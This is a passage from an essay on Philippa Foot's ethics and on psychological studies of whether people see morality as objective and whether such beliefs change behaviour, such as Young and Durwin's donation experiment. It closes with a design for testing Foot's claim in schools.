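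Foot answered that a person who accepts that it would be rational to do something, and then asks for a reason to do it, is asking for a reason when there are no more to give. This is right as far as it goes. Every theory of reasons has to stop somewhere, and Williams could not have given a further reason for deliberating soundly. But Martin has accepted only that human beings need promises, not that paying would be rational. Foot requires him to take a further step, from what his species needs to what *he* has reason to do.

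She would say that there is no further step, because what counts as good reasoning for a creature depends on the kind of creature it is. On this view, Martin is mistaken if he thinks he can step outside human life and judge it by a standard of reason that belongs to no species. This is a serious reply, and it puts some pressure on Martin to say what standard he is using. He can say that he is asking what would serve his own aims, which he has whether or not he holds any view about species, and he can live his whole life by that standard without confusion.

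A defender of Foot also has to explain why honesty belongs to the human form of life and cheating does not, since human societies have always had cheats. In some species of fish, a few small males breed by slipping into nests that larger males have built and guarded. Biologists regard living off the larger males' work as one of the ways these fish live, not as a defect, so showing that human cheats are a minority would not be enough to exclude cheating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still disagree about whether Foot's picture of stable forms of life fits modern biology. Her defenders reply that biologists need some such idea even to pick out living things.

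The more promising reply is that cheating is not part of a *good* human life. But this judgement contains an ethical standard, and a biologist could not arrive at it by observation. The American philosopher Micah Lott accepts this, and argues that Foot's view is compatible with irreducible facts about what people have reason to do, like the ones Scanlon believes in. Parisa Moosavi disagrees, because she thinks the point of Foot's theory was to place human beings in the natural world. If Lott is right, anyone who found Scanlon's facts mysterious may find the same mystery in Foot's later work. Moosavi's reading leaves less mystery, but makes Martin's question harder to answer.

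Williams was sceptical of attempts to show that bad people must be failing as human beings. He pointed to the man who is horrible but not at all miserable, and who would do very well by the standards of "the bright eye and the gleaming coat" that we apply to animals. Foot could agree that such a man might be in excellent health, since she placed the defect in his will. But then calling him defective seems to add little to calling him horrible.

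News of the Nazi camps during the war made Foot determined to find an answer to the Nazi. This view let her tell him that he had a reason to stop, and that the reason depended on facts about how people live, not on his feelings or on a law that nobody had made. She once wrote that communities without justice and charity are "apt to be wretched places to live", and gave Stalin's Russia and Sicily under the Mafia as examples. A camp guard could hardly deny this, but he might reply that he was not one of the people who suffered.

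## Does presenting morality as unconditional make people more sceptical or less moral?

Foot and Kant made opposite guesses, with little evidence, about how people respond to being told that morality binds them unconditionally. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have surveyed people about the status of moral claims, and a few have tested whether people's views of morality affect how they act.

Most of this research is about whether people are moral realists or, as many psychologists put it, whether they regard morality as *objective*. Foot was discussing a slightly different question, since Martin could believe that the wrongness of cheating is as objective as arithmetic and still ask why it should matter to him.

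### Do people think morality is objective?

One of the two usual ways researchers ask about this is to describe a disagreement. In a 2004 study by Wainryb and colleagues, children aged five to nine heard that Sarah thinks it is okay to hit and kick other children and that Sophie thinks it is wrong, then said whether only one belief was right or both were. The researchers counted "only one" as a realist answer and "both" as an antirealist one.

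The other way is to ask people about a single statement. In 2008 Goodwin and Darley showed people statements such as "Consciously discriminating against someone on the basis of race is morally wrong" and asked whether each was true, false, or "an opinion or attitude". They counted "true" and "false" as realist answers, and concluded that many participants saw their ethical beliefs as true independently of human minds. Joyce cited research of this kind as evidence that people ordinarily treat morality as objective, which supports one of the error theorist's premises.

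In *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, Pölzler (2016) argued that these answers do not show what the researchers thought they did. A cultural relativist believes that an act is wrong if most people in the relevant culture think it wrong, so she can call the statement about discrimination true without being a realist. She can also say that only Sophie is right, since the drawings showed the two girls face to face and they presumably belong to the same culture. In effect, Goodwin and Darley had separated people who think moral claims can be true or false from people who think such claims only express attitudes. Even so, 62 per cent of the answers in their first experiment were "an opinion or attitude", and in their second experiment 47 per cent denied that there was a correct answer.

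*How to Measure Moral Realism* (Pölzler, 2018) lists more problems. A person who is merely very sure that hitting is wrong may say "true" to show how sure they are. Some studies also confuse whether a moral rule is objective with how widely it applies. For example, it could be objectively true that eating meat is wrong for people today but was not wrong for our early ancestors.

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, designed a survey to avoid these mistakes. It took 45 minutes on average. The researchers taught participants the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about the nature of morality, then tested whether they had understood. Participants chose between theories of morality, and between metaphors that presented moral facts as discoveries, divine commandments, inventions or illusions. They also considered disagreements between two people from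 the same culture. Those who said only one person could be right then considered the same disagreement between people from different cultures.

Pölzler and Wright kept the 117 of their 172 American participants who were attentive enough. These participants gave antirealist answers to 77 per cent of the questions about morality in general and 89 per cent of the questions about particular issues. Half of them were consistently antirealist and nobody was consistently realist. When Pölzler and Wright rescored the disagreements about particular issues using the earlier method, the share of realist answers rose from 11 to 40 per cent. So that method probably made people look much more realist than they were.

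The new survey may instead be biased towards antirealism. Most of its questions offered four antirealist answers and two realist ones, so a person choosing at random would give an antirealist answer two times in three. Pölzler and Wright admit this, but they also made participants explain their choices in their own words, which should have discouraged random clicking. The survey included nothing as extreme as murder or rape, and its 45 minutes of instruction and reflection may have changed some people's minds. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) report in *Signaling (in)tolerance* that Goodwin and Darley found objectivist answers from only 17 per cent of people about euthanasia but 83 per cent about robbery. It seems that many Americans do not regard all of morality as objective, and that the proportion depends heavily on the issue and how the question is asked.

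This casts some doubt on the assumption, shared by Mackie and many of his opponents, that ordinary moral thinking is committed to objective values. It is weaker evidence about whether people take morality to have unconditional authority. Cultural relativism was one of the most popular views in the survey, and on that view cheating is wrong for Martin whatever he wants, because his culture's opinion settles the matter. But nobody asked the participants whether a man who cares about no one has a *reason* to keep his promises.

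The survey also suggests that people can reject objective morality without thinking that morality is a sham. Error theory accounted for only 4 per cent of the answers about morality in general and 9 per cent of those about particular issues. Most of the antirealists apparently thought that some things really are wrong, and that people or cultures make them so.

### The canvasser's question

*Moral realism as moral motivation* (Young and Durwin, 2012) describes the best-known experiment on whether these beliefs affect behaviour. Durwin stopped passers-by near subway stations in and around Boston while collecting for a charity that helps poor children. He asked one group whether they agreed that some things are just right or wrong, wherever in the world a person comes from. He asked another whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so no moral question has an absolutely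 right answer. He asked a third group neither question. Then he showed everyone the charity's pictures and asked for a donation.

Young and Durwin then ran an online study of 200 people and analysed data from 191 of them. Participants answered a realist question, an antirealist question or a neutral one about online research, and said how much of a possible $20 they would consider giving to a charity of their choice.

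| Question asked first | Street: people who donated | Online: average amount | Online: people who would give anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | 23 of 46 (50%) | $9.86 | 59 of 74 (80%) |
| Antirealist | 11 of 45 (24%) | $7.32 | 52 of 58 (90%) |
| None (street) or neutral (online) | 11 of 47 (23%) | $6.17 | 53 of 59 (90%) |

(Young and Durwin say only that the realist question doubled donations on the street, but the exact numbers of donors follow from their test statistics.)

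At first sight, this counts against Foot's view. The realist question doesn't explain why some things are "just" wrong, yet it seems to have made people more generous. But people who agreed that morality has no absolutely right answers gave about as often as people who had heard no question. So if the result is right, it shows that a reminder of objective morality can make people more generous, but not that doubting it makes them less generous.

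The street experiment has several weaknesses. Durwin knew which result he hoped for and tried to persuade anyone who first refused, so he may have unintentionally pressed some people harder than others. He also asked the questions in a fixed order rather than a random one. Young and Durwin report that canvassers who did not know the hypothesis got the same basic pattern, which lessens the concern about bias. But the groups were small, so the true difference between the realist group and the group that heard no question could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 45 percentage points. If four of the 23 donors had said no, the observed difference would not have been statistically significant.

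The online study is weaker confirmation than it looks. Participants named sums but handed over no money. The realist group named larger sums than the antirealist group, by about a third of a standard deviation, and larger sums than the neutral group, by about half of one. A standard deviation measures how much individual answers typically vary, and psychologists usually call half of one a medium-sized effect. But on the street the researchers had mainly compared how many people gave anything, and on that measure the online realist group came last, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

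It is also unclear how the questions affected anyone's beliefs. All but one of the people on the street agreed with whichever question they heard, and so did 195 of the 200 online. A single sentence is unlikely to have overturned many firm views. The realist question may just have made people think of strangers in other countries shortly before Durwin asked them to help some. Young and Durwin suggest that it might make people feel connected to others through a common morality. In that case the question worked by prompting the kind of concern on which Foot wanted to base morality.

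In 2013 Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak reported a similar effect, with people cheating more after exposure to moral relativism. They compared this to earlier experiments in which people seemed to cheat more after reading that free will is an illusion. Later research has cast doubt on those earlier findings.

### How much can a short prompt do?

Psychologists call this technique "priming". They briefly expose people to a word or an idea and see whether it changes what they do next. In one famous study, people who had been thinking about professors did 13 per cent better in a trivia quiz than people who had been thinking about football hooligans. Other researchers have since repeated several of the best-known priming experiments with many more people, and have often found no effect.

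One of these failures is close to Young and Durwin's subject. In 2008 Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on puzzles than people who had tried to recall ten books they had read at school. Young and Durwin cited this result and suggested that earlier moral and religious primes might have worked by making people think of morality as real. Researchers later repeated the experiment 25 times, with a total of 5,786 people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*, the reminder had no observable effect on cheating.

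Research on free will is even more informative, because its prompts did change people's beliefs. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues describe five attempts to repeat the original work on cheating, the largest with 982 people. *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* combines the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Texts that argued against free will reduced people's belief in it, but there was no evidence that this affected their behaviour. This fits Mill's view that beliefs about the source of duty have little influence on conduct.

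Nobody outside the original team seems to have repeated the Boston experiment. Its result may still hold up, but a claim that one sentence doubles the number of donors needs more support than this. Charities spend a great deal on training canvassers, and if the sentence worked that well, they would have a strong reason to teach it to every canvasser.

People who fear relativism argue in much the same way as Foot, though she reached the opposite warning. Scientific American's *Is Moral Relativism Really a Problem?* observes that warnings about relativism are mostly based on theoretical speculation. The critic considers what relativists believe, makes some assumptions about human psychology, and works out how such people will probably behave.

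In *Without God, everything is permitted?*, Yılmaz and Bahçekapılı found that people who had read a text arguing that moral truths are subjective were less confident that God exists. They also found that religious words made people more inclined to think of morality as objective, though this was another priming experiment and deserves the same caution. An attack on objective morality may therefore weaken some believers' faith more than their respect for promises. If they then behaved worse, it would be hard to tell whether the loss of faith or the loss of respect for promises was responsible.

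### How objectivists come across

Moss and colleagues studied what people think of someone who *says* that morality is objective. In their first experiment, 210 people read one answer that a man called John gave to a question about moral disagreement. He told some that only one side can be correct, and others that each side can be correct by its own standards. People who read the relativist answer thought John more tolerant, more empathetic and morally better, and were keener to have him as a neighbour or friend. In a second experiment, 200 people thought the objectivist more serious about morality but still preferred the relativist.

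In the third experiment, 440 participants each gave their opinion on four specific issues, from a set of 44, and then rated people who supposedly agreed or disagreed with them. They thought better of the character of someone who disagreed with them if he was a relativist, and of someone who agreed with them if he was an objectivist. In both cases they expected an objectivist to be more likely than a relativist to think badly of people who did not share his opinion. Moss and colleagues take this to show that calling a moral claim objective signals that you will not tolerate disagreement about it.

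This gives a different explanation for the distrust Foot noticed. Suppose an uncle tells his niece that sex before marriage is wrong for everyone, whatever they feel about it, and she thinks it is harmless. She may well come to dislike him and his moral views without finding anything he said mysterious. She may understand that he would think less of her for disagreeing, and a good explanation of what makes moral claims objective would not make her dislike that any less.

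Unlike the niece, Martin agrees that cheating is wrong. If the results apply to him, he should see his friend's firmness as a sign of good character, though that won't make him pay.

People seem to understand how their views about morality affect the impression they make. In a fourth experiment, 352 people said how they would try to make a good impression on someone. When that person disagreed with them, 67 per cent thought it more important to appear tolerant than committed to their values, compared with 21 per cent when the person agreed. They also gave more relativist answers when trying to please someone who disagreed. But in a fifth experiment, with 1,094 people, telling participants that someone who agreed or disagreed with them would judge their answers made no difference to what they said. So people can adjust what they say about morality to suit their audience, but it isn't clear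 that they usually do.

### Was it useful to feel that morality comes from outside?

In 2018 the philosopher Kyle Stanford proposed an evolutionary explanation of why moral demands feel external, as if they bound everyone regardless of what they want. If he is right, the feeling that Foot wanted to explain away may have helped make human cooperation possible.

Stanford's hypothesis starts from a difference between morality and taste. A man who loves ice cream will happily work with people who don't. If he felt the same way about honesty, he would keep his own promises but not bother to avoid people who break theirs, and they would soon take advantage of him. A man who feels that honesty is demanded of everyone will judge other people by the rule he follows himself. He will look for honest partners and shun cheats, so honest people will tend to deal with one another. In Gauthier's model, cooperators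 will then succeed together more often and cheats will find fewer people to exploit. Stanford thought that early humans who felt this way could safely become much more cooperative.

Moss and colleagues mention the objection that people do not regard all moral rules as objective. If the feeling of objectivity is what makes moral rules useful, it is odd that so many people lack it about so many issues. Their first two experiments also fit poorly with Stanford's account, since people who want reliable partners ought to prefer objectivists. The third experiment fits it better. When the other person shared their opinion, participants had no general preference for relativists as partners, and the more strongly they felt about an issue, the more they favoured the objectivist. They favoured the objectivist most on incest between father and daughter, racial discrimination and shooting into a crowd,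 where few people would want a partner who was relaxed about disagreement.

Stanford's hypothesis counts against Foot's hope that people would be no less loyal to morality if they saw themselves as volunteers, but not decisively. On his account, honest people are protected because they hold others to the rules they keep. Volunteers can do that too, since someone who cares about justice also cares whether the people around her are just, and has good reason to avoid those who aren't. Stanford could answer that concern takes time to grow, whereas people can feel a new rule as an external demand almost at once. Even so, a feeling that helped small groups of early humans cooperate may do less for people who have contracts, courts and public ratings of sellers.

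### Orders and explanations

None of these studies compares an order with an explanation, which is the comparison Foot's argument needs. The closest research is on how to persuade people to follow rules. In a study published in 2022, Nicole Legate and colleagues tested messages about social distancing on more than 25,000 people in 89 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. One group received a restrictive, shaming message, another received a message encouraging them to reflect and make their own choice, and a third received no message.

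The shaming message made people more likely to say they would keep their distance out of guilt, shame or fear of what others would think. It also made them feel more defiant than the gentler message did, though no more defiant than people who received no message. These differences were small, and neither message changed what people intended to do.

This gives Foot a little support, because people seem to resent orders slightly more than invitations to think for themselves. But a shaming message differs from a gentle one in tone as well as content. A Kantian can kindly explain that Martin owes his colleague the money, and a follower of Hume can shout at him about what promises do for society. If Martin resents being shouted at, we can't infer from that whether morality has unconditional authority, or whether he minds being told that it does.

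Public health rules also differ from most moral rules, because nearly everyone knew what social distancing was for. People who disliked the shaming message may have disliked the shaming but accepted the reason behind the rule. Foot worried about demands that nobody can give a reason for.

### An experiment that would test the claim

To test Foot's claim, researchers would have to separate whether a demand is unconditional from whether it comes with an explanation, since the two usually go together. They could randomly assign each school class to one of four courses of lessons about promises.

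| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **A reason for everyone, whatever they care about** | Pupils learn that they must keep their promises, and that there is no more to say. | Pupils learn the same thing, with the best defence a Kantian or a realist can offer. |
| **A reason for people who care about others** | Pupils learn that they should keep their promises if they care about other people. | Pupils learn how promises help people to rely on one another, and why anyone who cares about others has reason to keep them. |

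Foot should expect the first course, an unexplained demand on everyone, to produce the most distrust. If the explained version of the same demand produced just as much, the cause would be telling people that morality binds them whatever they care about, rather than any mystery. If both unexplained courses produced a lot of distrust, pupils would probably just dislike getting no explanation.

The researchers would need to ask the pupils separately whether people always have a reason to do what is right, whether anything is really right or wrong, and whether they trusted their teacher. They should also ask whether anything in the lessons had seemed mysterious, since Foot's explanation fails if the pupils who became distrustful found nothing mysterious in them.

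The researchers would also have to look at what pupils did. They could lend each pupil five pounds, have them promise to return it by Friday, and make it seem that nobody would check. If about 70 per cent would normally repay the money, the researchers would need roughly 1,250 pupils per course to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 75 per cent. They would need even more because pupils in the same class influence one another. Young and Durwin's street study had fewer than fifty people in each group.

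None of the studies described here does anything like this, and perhaps nobody has tried. Even a year of such lessons would follow ten or fifteen years at home, where most people first hear that they simply must not lie. Researchers can't decide at random how parents bring up their children. They could compare families that explain their rules with families that don't, but parents who explain may also be more patient and affectionate, and their children may trust them for that reason.
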